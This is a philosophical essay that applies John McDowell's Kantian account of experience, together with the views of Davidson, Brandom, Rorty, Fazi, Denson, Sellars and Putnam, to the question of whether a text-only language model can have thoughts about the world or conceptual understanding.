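# Whether a system without senses can have a conceptual understanding of the world

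## What McDowell means by receptivity and spontaneity

A text-only model is a language model whose training and input consist only of text. If a user types the opening lines of a story set in a kitchen, such a model may continue with the sentence "the kettle is boiling". This sentence raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is about reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing or kind it picks out. Does the model's word "kettle" refer to kettles? The second is about intentional content, which is what a state is about and how it represents that thing as being. Does anything inside the model represent a kettle as boiling? The third is about conceptual understanding. Does the model have the concepts that the sentence expresses, and can it use them in a judgement, or does it only produce the sentence? The answers can differ. For example, when a tourist reads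 a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrasebook, the words refer to things even though the tourist doesn't understand any of them.

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell argues that thought can be about the world only if thinkers can take in, through experience, how things are. A text-only model handles words fluently but has never seen or touched anything. It therefore appears to have one of the two capacities McDowell requires, which he calls spontaneity, and to lack the other, which he calls receptivity. He takes both terms from Immanuel Kant.

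### Kant's two capacities

Kant divides the mind's powers by where their activity starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020), he takes receptivity to be the mind's capacity to be affected by something else or by another part of itself. Receptivity needs a prompt from outside before it produces anything, while spontaneity can start its own activity.

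Receptivity belongs to sensibility, which yields sensations and what Kant calls intuitions. An intuition in Kant's sense is a representation that relates directly to a particular object, as when someone sees a particular kettle. Spontaneity belongs to the understanding and to reason, which yield concepts, judgements and inferences. A concept is general. The concept "kettle", for example, applies to any kettle, and it relates to a particular one only through features that many could share. Kant holds that judgements can be true or false, but that intuitions by themselves cannot.

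Beings like us need both receptivity and spontaneity to know objects. As Kant puts it in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." McDowell takes "empty" literally. A thought without content would be one in which the thinker thinks nothing, so it would not be a thought at all, however much the thinker manipulated concepts. The second half of the line describes the opposite failure, in which the senses deliver something but the subject cannot take it as being any particular way.

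McDowell uses "spontaneity" to mean the capacity to use concepts in judging, inferring and revising one's view. This is more than self-started activity, and the thinker is answerable for how she uses it. In a passage of *Mind and World* quoted in *‘Second Nature’, Knowledge, and Normativity* (Norris, 2011), McDowell says that active thinking carries a standing obligation to reflect on whether the links between one's thoughts are good, and to change the concepts themselves if reflection recommends it. Suppose Anna judges that the kettle is boiling because she sees steam, and then notices a humidifier behind it. She ought to reconsider, and she is at fault if she does not. Producing the right next sentence is much less than this, so a text-only model's fluency does not show that it has spontaneity in McDowell's sense and lacks only the senses.

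### The Given, and Davidson's way round it

McDowell set out his problem compactly in *Experiencing the World*, a lecture he gave at Münster in 1999, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature* with comments from students and faculty there. The problem is about content, and McDowell insists that it comes before any question about knowledge. He asks how we can have beliefs about a kettle at all, right or wrong, whereas a sceptic asks whether those beliefs amount to knowledge.

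McDowell thinks modern philosophers are drawn to two ideas that cannot both be true. The first is that thinking about the world must answer to what W. V. Quine called "the tribunal of experience". For a belief to be correct or incorrect in the light of how things are, the impressions the world makes on us must be able to count for or against it. The second idea comes from Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the space of reasons from the kind of order that natural science describes. The space of reasons is the network of relations in which one claim justifies, supports or excludes another. An impression seems to be a natural event, such as light striking a retina and nerves firing. Such an event causes other events, but it does not seem able to support or exclude a claim. Together, these claims imply that no thought is about the world. Nobody can accept that conclusion, so we must reject at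 least one of the premises.

One response is to keep the first idea and insist that raw sensory input does justify beliefs. Sellars called this the Myth of the Given, the Given being a supposed input that involves no concepts and yet justifies beliefs. The problem is that such an input could cause a belief but not justify it. Suppose we ask Anna why she thinks the kettle is boiling, and she says that there is steam. If we keep asking why, at some point she runs out of further beliefs and has only her sensory input left to cite. If that input involves no concepts, nothing in it presents the kettle or the steam as being any way at all. It may well have caused her belief, but a blow to the head might also cause a belief about kettles, and nobody would call the blow a reason.

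The Münster lecture compares the mind to a wax tablet and an impression to a dent in it. A theorist who examined the dent might work out what had made it, and so have a reason to believe something about the world, but the dent itself would not be a reason for the mind that had it. McDowell adds that replacing the wax with sophisticated physiology changes nothing. He thinks Quine made the mistake of treating such an effect as a reason when he described experience as the irritation of nerve endings and still wanted it to serve as a test of our beliefs. The same caution applies to machines. If an engineer can decode a machine's inner state and learn something from it, that does not show that the state gives the machine a reason to judge anything.

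Donald Davidson drops the other idea. In his coherentism, "nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief". The kettle causes Anna to believe that it is boiling, and her experience is part of how it does so, but only the belief's fit with the rest of what she believes justifies it. Davidson still meant to keep thought connected to the world. He held that, in the basic cases, our beliefs are about the objects that typically cause them, and he wrote of restoring "unmediated touch with the familiar objects" that make our opinions true or false.

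McDowell thinks Davidson's account fails. He argues in *Mind and World* that if experience only causes beliefs, the operations of spontaneity are "rationally unconstrained from outside themselves", and he compares such thought to spinning without friction. Beliefs must already have content before they can cohere, so on McDowell's view Davidson assumes the content he needs to explain.

In 1999 McDowell put the complaint more modestly. He said that Davidson throws out the first idea by force without explaining why it seemed so compelling, while he himself can explain why the second seemed compelling and where it goes wrong. That is an advantage for anyone who finds both ideas compelling. A reader who never thought that beliefs had to answer to experience, as opposed to being caused by it, may not feel that Davidson owes an explanation. Much of the later disagreement about machines also depends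 on whether beliefs have to answer to experience. For a Davidsonian, the right sort of causal connection to kettles could be enough for a system's states to be about kettles, provided the rest of its beliefs were in place.

### Experience that already involves concepts

McDowell responds by denying that a natural event must fall outside the space of reasons. He agrees with Sellars that this space is distinct from the kind of explanation the natural sciences give, but he holds that nature includes more than those sciences explain. Human beings also have a second nature, which consists of the abilities and habits of response they acquire through upbringing. *Training, Transformation and Education* (Bakhurst, 2015) quotes McDowell's summary from *Mind and World*, that humans "are born mere animals" and "are transformed into thinkers and intentional agents", chiefly by learning a language. Using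 concepts acquired in this way is as natural to a person as walking, so an impression can be a natural event and still involve concepts.

McDowell distinguishes between exercising a conceptual capacity and having it actualized. When Anna judges that the kettle is boiling, she exercises her concepts of kettle and of boiling by putting them together and making up her mind. When she glances into the kitchen and sees that the kettle is boiling, the same concepts come into play in the same combination, but this time the kettle's effect on her eyes combines them. She does not choose how things look to her, and in that sense perception is entirely passive.

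Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, one of the commentators at Münster, compared this to a film hero who has trained in martial arts for years. The hero normally decides, freely and responsibly, to use his skills against villains, but he might train until the mere sight of a villain triggers them. He would then make moves he had learned for deliberate use without deciding to make them.

For McDowell, then, an experience has the same content as the judgement Anna could make on the strength of it. This is how he avoids the Given. Nothing non-conceptual has to support a belief, because the experience already presents things as being a certain way, and so can bear on what to believe as well as any judgement can. But an experience is not a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still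 look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they match, so she has the experience without judging that they differ.

The content of Anna's experience is that the kettle is boiling. If all goes well, that is also a fact, and McDowell holds that she is then aware of the fact itself, rather than of an inner picture from which she has to infer what is happening in the kitchen. This is what he means by "taking in how things are".

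Robert Brandom, another philosopher in the line of Sellars, found this last part unnecessary. Physical events in Anna's sense organs cause her judgement, and the fact that the kettle is boiling makes it right, so he sees no need for an experience that does both. McDowell answers that a fact can bear on whether Anna judges well only if it is available to her, and that her experience is simply the fact's being available to her, not something that stands between her and the kettle. If Brandom is right, observation might take only reliable responses to the surroundings and a mastery of what follows from what, and a device with a sensor and a good command of inference would be a serious candidate for an observer. If McDowell is right, we would still have to ask whether anything was available to the device.

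McDowell doesn't treat the two capacities as fully separable. Michael Williams accused him of foundationalism, the view that knowledge rests on a bottom layer that depends on nothing else. McDowell replied, following Sellars, that observations and other beliefs depend on each other. Anna's other beliefs about the kitchen rest on what she sees, but she can see that the kettle is boiling only because she knows a fair amount about water, heat and kettles. No one could have the observations first and acquire a view of the world afterwards. So receptivity, as McDowell understands it in human beings, can't be separated from the rest of the mind and studied alone, or added as a separate part to something that lacks it.

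Norris doubts that McDowell's position is stable. McDowell says that experience lets "the layout of reality" exert a rational influence on thought, and to Norris this can sound as if reality itself had a rational structure, which is close to what Hegel and the other German idealists held. McDowell does deny that the world lies "outside an outer boundary that encloses the conceptual sphere", by which he means that no fact is in principle beyond the reach of concepts. But he also holds that the world is independent of anyone's thinking about it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether he can hold both views, but the requirement that thought answer to experience can stand either way.

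### The revision of 2008

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), fourteen years after *Mind and World*, McDowell wrote that two of his earlier assumptions "now strike me as wrong". The first was that if experience involves concepts, it must have propositional content, the kind a judgement or a whole sentence has, such as *that the kettle is boiling*. The second was that the content of an experience must include everything the experience lets a person know without inference.

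McDowell's example against the second assumption is someone who knows birds and sees a cardinal. She knows, without working it out, that it is a cardinal. Someone next to her who has never heard of cardinals may see the bird just as well. On the old view, the concept of a cardinal had to be part of only the first person's experience. McDowell now says that the bird may be visually present to both in the same way, and that the first person also uses an ability to recognize cardinals.

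On the first assumption, McDowell now says that experience has what he calls intuitional content, borrowing Kant's word. Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, traces the change mainly to criticism from Charles Travis, who had argued that perception presents things to us and that it is up to us to say how they are. McDowell partly agrees. An experience of the kettle makes the kettle present, with its shape, colour and place on the stove, but it does not have the sentence-like structure of a claim, which McDowell calls discursive content. He still counts the experience as conceptual, and still thinks he avoids the Given, because everything in it is in a form that the perceiver could pick out, find a word for and put into a judgement.

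Critics have attacked the new version as well. Browning argues against the account of intuitional content, and *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) defends the 1994 view against both corrections. One reason to prefer the 1994 view is that it gives experience and judgement exactly the same content, so it is easy to see how one can support the other. In the new version, judgement has a structure that experience lacks, and McDowell needs the notion of content that is ready for articulation to account for the difference. But the earlier view makes seeing a kitchen rather like reading a list of statements off it, which is hard to believe. Both versions keep the main requirement that the thinker is passive, her concepts are already involved, and she encounters the thing itself.

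### Animals, and the reverse case

This is a demanding account of experience, and the obvious worry is that some creatures seem to perceive perfectly well without meeting its demands. A dog, for example, keeps away from a hot kettle. McDowell accepts that animals without reason have perceptual sensitivity to features of their surroundings. He says that humans have it too, in a special form that comes with having concepts. On his view, the dog cannot take the kettle's being hot as a fact, one that could count against something else it believed or that it could call into question.

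Kant held a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said in his lectures on logic that animals have conscious representations and use them to tell objects apart, but he denied that they have understanding or, in the strict sense, cognition. Scholars disagree about how far to rely on those remarks. Maura Tumulty observes that philosophers who make language central to experience are usually quick to list what animals may still have, such as causal responses to their environment or awareness of its biologically important features.

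Critics think the list is too short, and it leaves McDowell with the awkward question of how infants, if they start as mere animals, come to respond to reasons. Bakhurst describes the usual picture: training gets the child to conform to correct practice before the child can see why it is correct, and understanding grows until the child has mastered the practice. This is a plausible description of growing up, but it does less to explain how drill could produce insight. That gap is relevant to systems formed entirely by a kind of drill.

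Unlike the dog, which has sensitivity but no concepts, a text-only model would have words but no sensitivity to the things they are about. Kant's line about empty thoughts suggests that one can't have concepts at all without anything to apply them to in perception. If so, the model would have no concepts either.

### A three-part test

For going through particular cases it helps to break "taking in how things are" into parts. A system takes in how things are when:

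1. a fact affects the system;
2. the resulting state has the content that things are so;
3. that state is a reason for what the system then judges.

This formulation is a reconstruction of McDowell's view, drawn mainly from the Münster lecture. He does not present his view as a test, and he might well dislike the list, since he thinks of its three parts as aspects of one event and would not want anyone to build the second on the first. The wording of the second part follows his earlier view. On his 2008 view, it should say that the state presents things in a form that the thinker can articulate as the judgement that they are so.

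Some of these parts can be present without the others. An electric kettle has a switch that cuts the power when steam reaches it. The boiling affects the switch, which is the first part, but nobody thinks the switch has a view about the water. The dog is affected too, and its state may or may not have some simpler kind of content, but McDowell would deny that it has the third part. A man who hallucinates a boiling kettle has a state with the right content, but no boiling kettle is affecting him. And someone might see the kettle boil, ignore what she sees, and believe that it is boiling because her horoscope said it would. Her experience still gives her a reason to judge that it is boiling, so she has taken in the fact, but her belief does not rest on that experience.

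The test bears most directly on content and understanding. It does not settle questions about reference, because a word might refer without relying on the speaker's own experience, as with the tourist and the phrasebook.

To apply McDowell's account to a text-only model, one needs to know roughly how such a model is made. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, set at random, and a very large body of text, which a program cuts into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose that after "the kettle is" the text has "boiling". If the network gave "boiling" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; if it gave 0.8,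 the penalty is about 0.22. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process through what may be trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the network on example answers, or on ratings of its own answers, so that it replies to questions instead of merely continuing text. In use, the model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text from which it predicts the next. Kettles affect this process only through what people have written about them.

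By 2026 few of the leading models are limited to text. They take images as well, and many can call tools, for example to search the web or run a program, and act on the results. The text-only model is therefore a limiting case. It matters because if text alone could give a system content or understanding, we would see it in a model that has nothing else.

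## A model trained only on text, judged by McDowell's argument

McDowell does not seem to have written or spoken about language models. The argument below is one that others can build from his premises:

1. A state is a thought about the world only if it is answerable to how things are.
2. A thinker's states are answerable to how things are only if experience can give the thinker reasons for them.
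3. A text-only model has no experience.
4. So none of a text-only model's states is a thought about the world.

The premises entail the conclusion, so anyone who thinks a text-only model has thoughts about kettles must reject at least one premise. The conclusion is that the model lacks intentional content. If that is true, the model also lacks conceptual understanding, because for McDowell someone has a concept only if she can use it in thoughts that have content. The argument leaves open whether the model's words refer.

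### What a text-only model answers to

By "answerable", McDowell means both that how things are must settle whether the state is correct, and that the thinker must have something to correct when it is not. A thermometer meets the first condition in a sense, since its reading is wrong if the room is colder than it indicates, but it has nothing to correct. McDowell treats it as part of judging that a judgement is correct or incorrect depending on whether things are as the thinker judges them to be.

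A text-only model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true, and this might seem to show already that the model fails by McDowell's standard. Suppose a writer's kettle was stone cold and she wrote "the kettle is boiling" anyway, in a story or by mistake. The training penalty is still smaller if the network gave "boiling" a high probability, because the penalty depends only on what she wrote. People mostly write true things about kettles, so a network that predicts their text well will often produce truths. Later training on ratings also rewards the network for producing what the raters approve of.

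This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a process can select for one thing and produce states that are about another. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving offspring, not for having true beliefs, yet we have beliefs that are true or false depending on how things are. The case against the model therefore depends on the other two premises.

### Davidson: causes and an interpreter

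Davidson rejects the second premise because he thinks experience only causes beliefs. He explains how beliefs have content through the example of an interpreter who arrives among people whose language nobody has translated. She can observe which sentences they hold true and in what circumstances, but she doesn't know what the sentences mean or what the people believe, and she can't work out either without the other. So she assumes that the speakers are right about most things, as she sees it, and looks for the conditions under which they hold each sentence true. If they say a certain sentence when a kettle boils, she first guesses that it means the kettle is boiling, then revises the guess as more evidence comes in. Davidson thought that what such an interpreter could learn from all the evidence is all there is to what the speakers mean and believe.

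Suppose an interpreter tries to work out what a text-only model's states are about. The model produces "the kettle is boiling" after certain tokens, not when kettles boil. If she looks for the regular cause of this output, she finds two candidates: the tokens just before it and, much further back, the kettles that led people to write about kettles. Her choice determines whether the model's states are about text or about kettles.

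Davidson usually preferred the more distant cause. He held that the object of a thought is the thing on which two creatures' reactions converge, as when a child and her teacher both respond to the same kettle. A text-only model never responds to an object with someone else in this way. Davidson also described believers as people with "intentions, desires, sense organs". In "Turing's Test" (1990), he objected that a typed conversation hides what an interpreter most needs to know, which is how the machine's words connect with things. So a defender of text-only models can use Davidson's reason for dropping the second premise, but still has to show that a causal route through other people's writing is the right sort.

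McDowell's answer to Davidson uses a brain in a vat that a scientist feeds with electrical signals. A Davidsonian can say that most of the brain's beliefs are true, because they are about the electronic surroundings that regularly cause them. In *Mind and World* McDowell complains that this reply "works the wrong way round". The worry was that our beliefs might be out of touch with the world, and the reply keeps them true by changing what they are about, which leaves us less sure than before of what we believe. One can always argue in the same way that a text-only model has mostly true beliefs, by saying that its "kettle" states are about patterns in text. On McDowell's view this shows only that an interpreter can pair the states with something, without explaining how anything is present to the model as being one way rather than another.

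A Davidsonian can fairly ask what that further thing is supposed to be. The question is a good one in the human case, because both sides agree that Anna has beliefs about kettles and differ only over what makes those beliefs possible. The model is a harder case for Davidson because two assignments of content fit its behaviour, and his usual method of choosing between them needs a shared object, which is missing here.

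### Rorty and Brandom: answering to other people

Richard Rorty shared Davidson's view of experience and added that justification is something speakers do with one another. Only other speakers can ask Anna why she thinks the kettle is boiling and accept or reject her reasons. *Unbounded Naturalism* says that Rorty and Davidson advise talking about language instead of experience, and explains this advice by Rorty's assumption that all talk of experience leads to some kind of foundationalism. Rorty also thought the wish to answer to the world was a relic of the wish to answer to God, and that people would do better to answer only to each other.

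Having no senses is no obvious obstacle on this view. Users often challenge a text-only model, and it defends or retracts what it wrote. Rorty would probably have said that whether it counts as a fellow speaker depends on whether we find it useful to treat it as one.

McDowell replied in "Towards Rehabilitating Objectivity" (2000). Like Rorty, he does not want to answer to an authority beyond all human practices, but he points out that those practices include a norm that our peers do not set. Suppose everyone in an office agrees that the kettle is boiling, but nobody has looked. None of them will criticize the others. If the kettle is off, they are all still wrong, because their claim was about the kettle, not about what the office would accept. We can see this without stepping outside language, just by meaning what we say. McDowell seems to have the stronger argument, and it matters for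 a text-only model because the model learns in training what people tend to write, including their shared mistakes.

Robert Brandom accepts that people can agree on something that isn't true, and tries to explain the difference between truth and agreement by social practice. When Anna announces that the kettle is boiling, her colleague Ben keeps track of both what she has committed herself to and what he takes to be so. Everyone does this for everyone else, so everyone has a use for the distinction between what a speaker thinks and what is the case, though nobody has final authority on what is the case. If Ben knows that Anna is reliable about kettles, he can also vouch for her report, even if she could not defend it.

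McDowell objected that a fact can bear on how well Anna judges only if it is available to her. The same objection applies to Ben. His belief about the kettle needs content as much as hers does, and if his experience merely causes that belief, we have to explain how both their beliefs are connected to the kettle, not just Anna's.

The disagreement matters in practice when a user who can see the kettle corrects a text-only model that gets it wrong. For Brandom, such correction could be a large part of what makes the model's claims answerable to the kettle, and a model that talks to people who can see would be much better placed than one that talks only to other models. For McDowell, only the user has taken in the fact, even if the model accepts the correction.

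### Is training text a kind of experience?

A natural reply to the third premise is that a text-only model does have an input. Developers train it on more text than any person could read, most of it written by people who had seen kettles. Whether that amounts to experience depends on the role the text plays in the model.

McDowell says that the Given offers "exculpations", or excuses, "where we wanted justifications". He gives the example of a woman found in a place from which she has been banished. If a tornado dropped her there, nobody can blame her, because her arrival was not something she did. But the tornado does not give her a good reason for coming. In the same way, a raw sensory impact could at most excuse Anna's belief about the kettle.

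Training seems to be like the tornado in that it causes an output without giving the model a reason for it. If nearly every text in a training set contained the same mistake about kettles and the model repeated it, nobody would blame the model, because the training would completely explain the output. Training explains the output in the same way when the texts are right and the model repeats a truth. Anna can also pick up a mistake from a manual, but she sees the page, understands the sentence and may wonder whether the manual is out of date. During training, the network never encounters a passage as something it could believe or doubt.

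In discussing McDowell, *Naturalism Realism and Normativity* considers what it means for judgements to "come from" experience. If experience only causes them, that does not explain how they have content rather than being what Rorty called marks and noises. The same problem arises if the writers' experience indirectly causes a model's output through the text it was trained on.

The text that shapes a language model does carry information about the world, though. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on Martin Heidegger, who held that we first meet a hammer as something to build with, in a network of purposes and other tools, and only later as an object with a handle and a head. People live among such relations, and their writing preserves traces of them, which a language model uses to become fluent. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*,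 likewise hold that the statistics of a body of text reflect part of what words mean, but not all of it. A model can therefore learn a lot about kettles from text. This bears on how much information the model's internal states carry. Whether that information gives the model a reason is a separate question, since McDowell's wax tablet carried information too.

A better objection is that children also begin with drill and still become thinkers. So although training only causes changes in the model, and is therefore not experience, the finished model may still have reasons. It might have something like experience later, when it is in use.

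Suppose a user types that the switch on the kettle has just clicked off, and asks whether the water has boiled. The model answers that it has, and gives the switch as a reason. This time the text is present while the model works out its answer. The text certainly affects the model, but the two sides dispute whether the resulting state has the content that the switch clicked off. Someone who uses McDowell's argument would be reasoning in a circle if she said that the model has no concepts because it has no experience, and that the prompt is not an experience because the model has no concepts.

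When a user sends a model a message about a kettle, the model receives a fact about what the user typed. If the user is lying or writing a play, the model receives the same tokens, and only more text could ever count against them. A person who gets the same message can walk into the kitchen and check. This makes it hard to describe the prompt as an experience of the kettle, though the argument leaves open whether it is an experience of a message. The third premise is plausible if "experience" means experience of the things the text is about, which is also the meaning McDowell's reasoning requires.

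### How much experience, and whose?

The second premise does not specify how closely each thought has to be tied to experience. It could be any of these:

- Every concept needs experience of the things that fall under it.
- The whole network of a thinker's concepts needs some experience somewhere.
- The thinker must once have had experience, but need not have it now.

McDowell does not think that every concept needs its own experience. That view would be implausible, since we have concepts of neutrinos and the year 1066, which nobody alive has seen. He also rejects the idea that we form even observational concepts one by one, by picking an element out of raw experience. He comes closest to requiring a specific experience in the case of colour, because he thinks we can't understand what it is for something to be red apart from what it is for something to look red.

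*Mind and World* best supports applying the requirement to the whole network of concepts. On McDowell's account, the concepts that come into play when Anna sees the kettle belong to a network of capacities for active thought, and she can use them in experience only because she can also use them in the rest of her thinking. Concepts far from perception bear on the world through their links with concepts close to it. McDowell also says that because "our cognitive predicament" is to meet the world through the senses, an account of how thought is directed at the world must begin with the empirical world. That wording is about beings like us, so it leaves a little room for a thinker in a different predicament, although McDowell does not describe one.

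McDowell gives less support to a purely historical requirement. His account of upbringing makes a thinker's past important, but his account of experience concerns what is available to the thinker when she judges. He doesn't seem to say what would happen to the thoughts of someone who lost every sense at forty.

A text-only model fails all three requirements as they stand. It has no experience of kettles, no experience at the edges of its network, and no past experience. The only reading that might help it is a communal version of the network requirement, in which the network belongs to everyone who uses the language and the experience can be anyone's. Near the end of *Mind and World*, McDowell describes a natural language, which human children inherit, as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". A training set contains much of that store, which seems to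 favor the model, but the children he is describing can already see and hear when they begin to learn a language. The communal reading is closer to Brandom than to McDowell. Someone could adopt it and keep much of McDowell's picture, but they would have to give up his demand that the facts be available to the thinker herself.

### Fazi and Denson on a world inside the model

If the model's states are not about the world, they might be about nothing or about something else. Fazi (2024), who like McDowell starts from Kant, argues for the second in *The Computational Search for Unity*. She uses an older sense of "synthetic", a word people now apply to the output of generative AI because it is artificial. In the older sense, synthesis is the combining of many representations into one ordered whole. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and works with the relations among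 these lists. Fazi holds that the model thereby organizes its representations into a stable, if imperfect, whole, which she calls "not the world as such but a world". She grants that the model senses nothing and that its words lack a referent. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it connects neither with childhood summers on the Mediterranean.

In effect, Fazi keeps Kant's combining activity but drops the senses that gave it something to combine. The obvious objection is Kant's remark that thoughts without content are empty. She can reply that she is not trying to build a human mind in a computer. In her view, Kant's thinking subject is a formal condition of knowledge rather than a person, and the unity she looks for in a model belongs to a structure rather than a self.

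The media theorist Shane Denson accepts that models produce real language by a kind of synthesis, but does not accept that they do it in a world of their own. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, borrows Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes, which are supposed to be ways of organizing experience so different that people with different schemes in effect live in different worlds. Davidson treats a scheme as a language, or a set of languages that can be translated into one another. To find a truly alien scheme, we would have to find a language we could not translate at all, but then we would have no reason to think it was a language. If translation fails only in places, we can find those places only because we agree about most of the rest.

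Denson applies this to the false statements called hallucinations. We can identify one as a mistake only if we take most of the model's output to be about the same things we talk about. So he argues that once we accept the output as language, we have to accept that it is about our world. The output is connected to the world indirectly, through the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. Training breaks up their individual statements, but their beliefs about things like seas and kettles still shape the output in the aggregate. In Denson's phrase, the model depends on humans as "its own exteriorized senses". He doesn't put models on a par with people, and suggests that Heidegger's description of animals as "poor in world" might suit machines better.

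Fazi disagrees, arguing in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that a hallucination is a mistake only for the people who read it. The model has produced a probable continuation, as it always does, and people and machines share tokens without having the same things to talk about. She also thinks that Davidson misread the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom he criticized for describing scientists as working "in different worlds." Kuhn came to hold that translation fails only among certain groups of related terms, and that people can still communicate when it does. Fazi ends up with three worlds: the machine's, ours, and one that the two might come to share.

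One problem with Fazi's reply is her claim that, from the model's side, its outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings of representations". If their truth consists only in that coherence, a model that consistently encoded Sydney as the capital of Australia would not be mistaken. McDowell would see here the same frictionless spinning he found in Davidson, although Fazi welcomes it. But she does not claim that the model has thoughts about our world, and she reserves judgement on whether it understands anything. She therefore accepts something close to the argument's conclusion, and would disagree with McDowell about whether a model's states can represent anything if nothing outside the model determines whether they are correct.

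Denson's argument is more convincing about the output than about the model. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that speakers hold true. Denson concedes that we don't take a model to hold anything true, so he uses the writers' beliefs instead. That gives us good grounds for reading "kettle" in the output as referring to kettles, but it doesn't give the model any beliefs, and Denson sees no reason to say that the computer uses language. Nobody thinks that a printed railway timetable has beliefs about trains, even though it is about trains in our world and we can spot its misprints because most of its entries are right.

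## Putnam's talking machine and Harnad's dictionary

A railway timetable is about trains because people who know about trains write and read it. Hilary Putnam asked what it would take for something that produces words to refer to things without help from such people. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he describes a talking machine much like a text-only language model.

### The ant and the imitation game

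Putnam starts with an ant crawling across a patch of sand. By chance, its trail ends up looking like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people, on reflection, would say that the ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of depicting anyone. Putnam adds that if the trail had happened to spell Churchill's name, the ant still would not have referred to anyone.

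Putnam thinks that thoughts need a connection to what they represent as much as marks do, so giving the ant a mind would not by itself connect it to Churchill. He imagines people on a planet without trees who find a sheet of paper that looks to us like a painting of a tree but is really the result of spilled paint. Their mental image of it may be exactly like our image of a tree, but it is not an image of a tree, because no tree had any part in producing it.

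The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the principle behind these examples a "causal constraint": a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. Almost everything has some causal connection with almost everything else, so much of the dispute about language models is over which connections are appropriate.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a questioner holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Putnam turns this "imitation game" into a test for reference. If the questioner can't tell her unseen partner from someone who uses words as she does, she concludes that the partner's words refer to the same things as hers. Putnam considers the test inconclusive because he can describe a machine that would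 pass it while referring to nothing.

The machine follows a program that takes in sentences and produces sentences. It has no eyes, ears or hands, and the program makes no provision for them. It can talk beautifully about the scenery of New England, but it couldn't recognize an apple if one were in front of it. Putnam says that two of these machines, coupled together, could go on fooling each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared. Each machine's next sentence depends only on its program and the sentences it has received, so the disappearance of apples wouldn't affect the conversation. Putnam calls this exchange "syntactic play" and says that it resembles intelligent talk only in the way the ant's trail resembles a caricature.

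Two people chatting about apples in a windowless room would not notice at once that apples had vanished either. But one of them might go out to buy some and find none, which would change the conversation. Neither machine could do anything that would reveal that apples were gone.

### Into language, within it, and out of it

Putnam borrows from Sellars to describe what the machine lacks. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, lists three types of behaviour that he considers essential to any language. For the word "apple" they might look like this:

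- **A language-entry transition:** Anna sees an apple and says "that's an apple".
- **A move within language:** she goes from "that's an apple" to "that's a fruit", and avoids saying that it is an apple but not a fruit.
- **A language-exit transition** (Sellars says "departure"): she says "I'll pick up the apple", and picks it up.

Putnam's machine can only go from one sentence to another. It can infer "that's a fruit" from "that's an apple" as reliably as anyone, but it never says the first sentence because an apple is present, or picks up an apple because of a sentence. A text-only model is in the same position. It may write "I will now peel the apple", but it can only follow that with more text.

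For Sellars, the way a model learns is not the problem. He describes speech as "pattern-governed" behaviour. Children learn the right patterns because adults reinforce some utterances and discourage others, not because the children intend to follow a rule. They start by making noises that sound like words, and Sellars counts the noises as words once the child has learned how they function. Developers train a model in a broadly similar way. But a child's training covers all three kinds of behaviour, and the parents who correct her use of "apple" can usually see the apple.

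*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* (2025), a conference abstract that recommends Sellars's distinctions for the study of language models, suggests that dialogue with people makes up for what a bare model lacks by letting the system reach the real world. The suggestion has some merit, since a model that talks with people is not cut off in the way that Putnam's pair of machines is. If apples vanished, users would soon type messages about it. But those messages are already language. When a user types "there's an apple on my desk" and the model answers "then there's fruit on your desk", the user has made the language-entry transition and the model has made an inference. Together they have all three kinds of move, but that doesn't settle whether the model's word refers because the user's does.

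Language-entry transitions alone aren't enough either. A sorting machine in a packing plant might print "apple" whenever an apple passes its camera. It can't infer anything from the label, and few people would say that it has made a claim about apples. Sellars can explain this, since he requires all three kinds of behaviour. But Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, complains that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are, or gives any basis for evaluating them. This is a problem here because we want to know what turns a reaction to an apple into a move in a language, and how many such moves a system needs. McDowell would also require more than an appropriate response, since he thinks the apple itself must give the speaker a reason.

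### The brain in a vat

Putnam's best-known example is a thinker that has inputs and outputs, but of the wrong kind. He imagines that all sentient creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat. A computer sends their nerve endings the signals that eyes and ears would send, and adjusts the signals when the brains try to move, so everything seems normal to them. The arrangement came about by chance, so nobody who had seen an apple designed it.

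When one of these brains thinks "that's an apple", Putnam denies that it is thinking about apples, because it would have had the same thought even if apples had never existed. At most, its word "apple" refers to apples in the shared illusion, or to the electrical signals or program features that produce the experience. This gives Putnam an unusual argument against the sceptic. A brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, so when it thinks "we are brains in a vat", its thought is false. If we are not in a vat, the thought is false for us too.

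Putnam's view of what the brain's words refer to is close to the Davidsonian reply that McDowell rejected, on which the brain has mostly true beliefs about its electronic surroundings. McDowell discusses that reply, which Rorty attributed to Davidson, in the first lecture of *Mind and World*, and a footnote there gives his reason for rejecting it more exactly. His objection isn't that the brain would be wrong about what its own beliefs are about. If the brain protests that its belief is about a book, one can answer that it is, given what "a book" means when the brain uses it. The reinterpretation changes both the belief and the brain's beliefs about that belief, so they still match.

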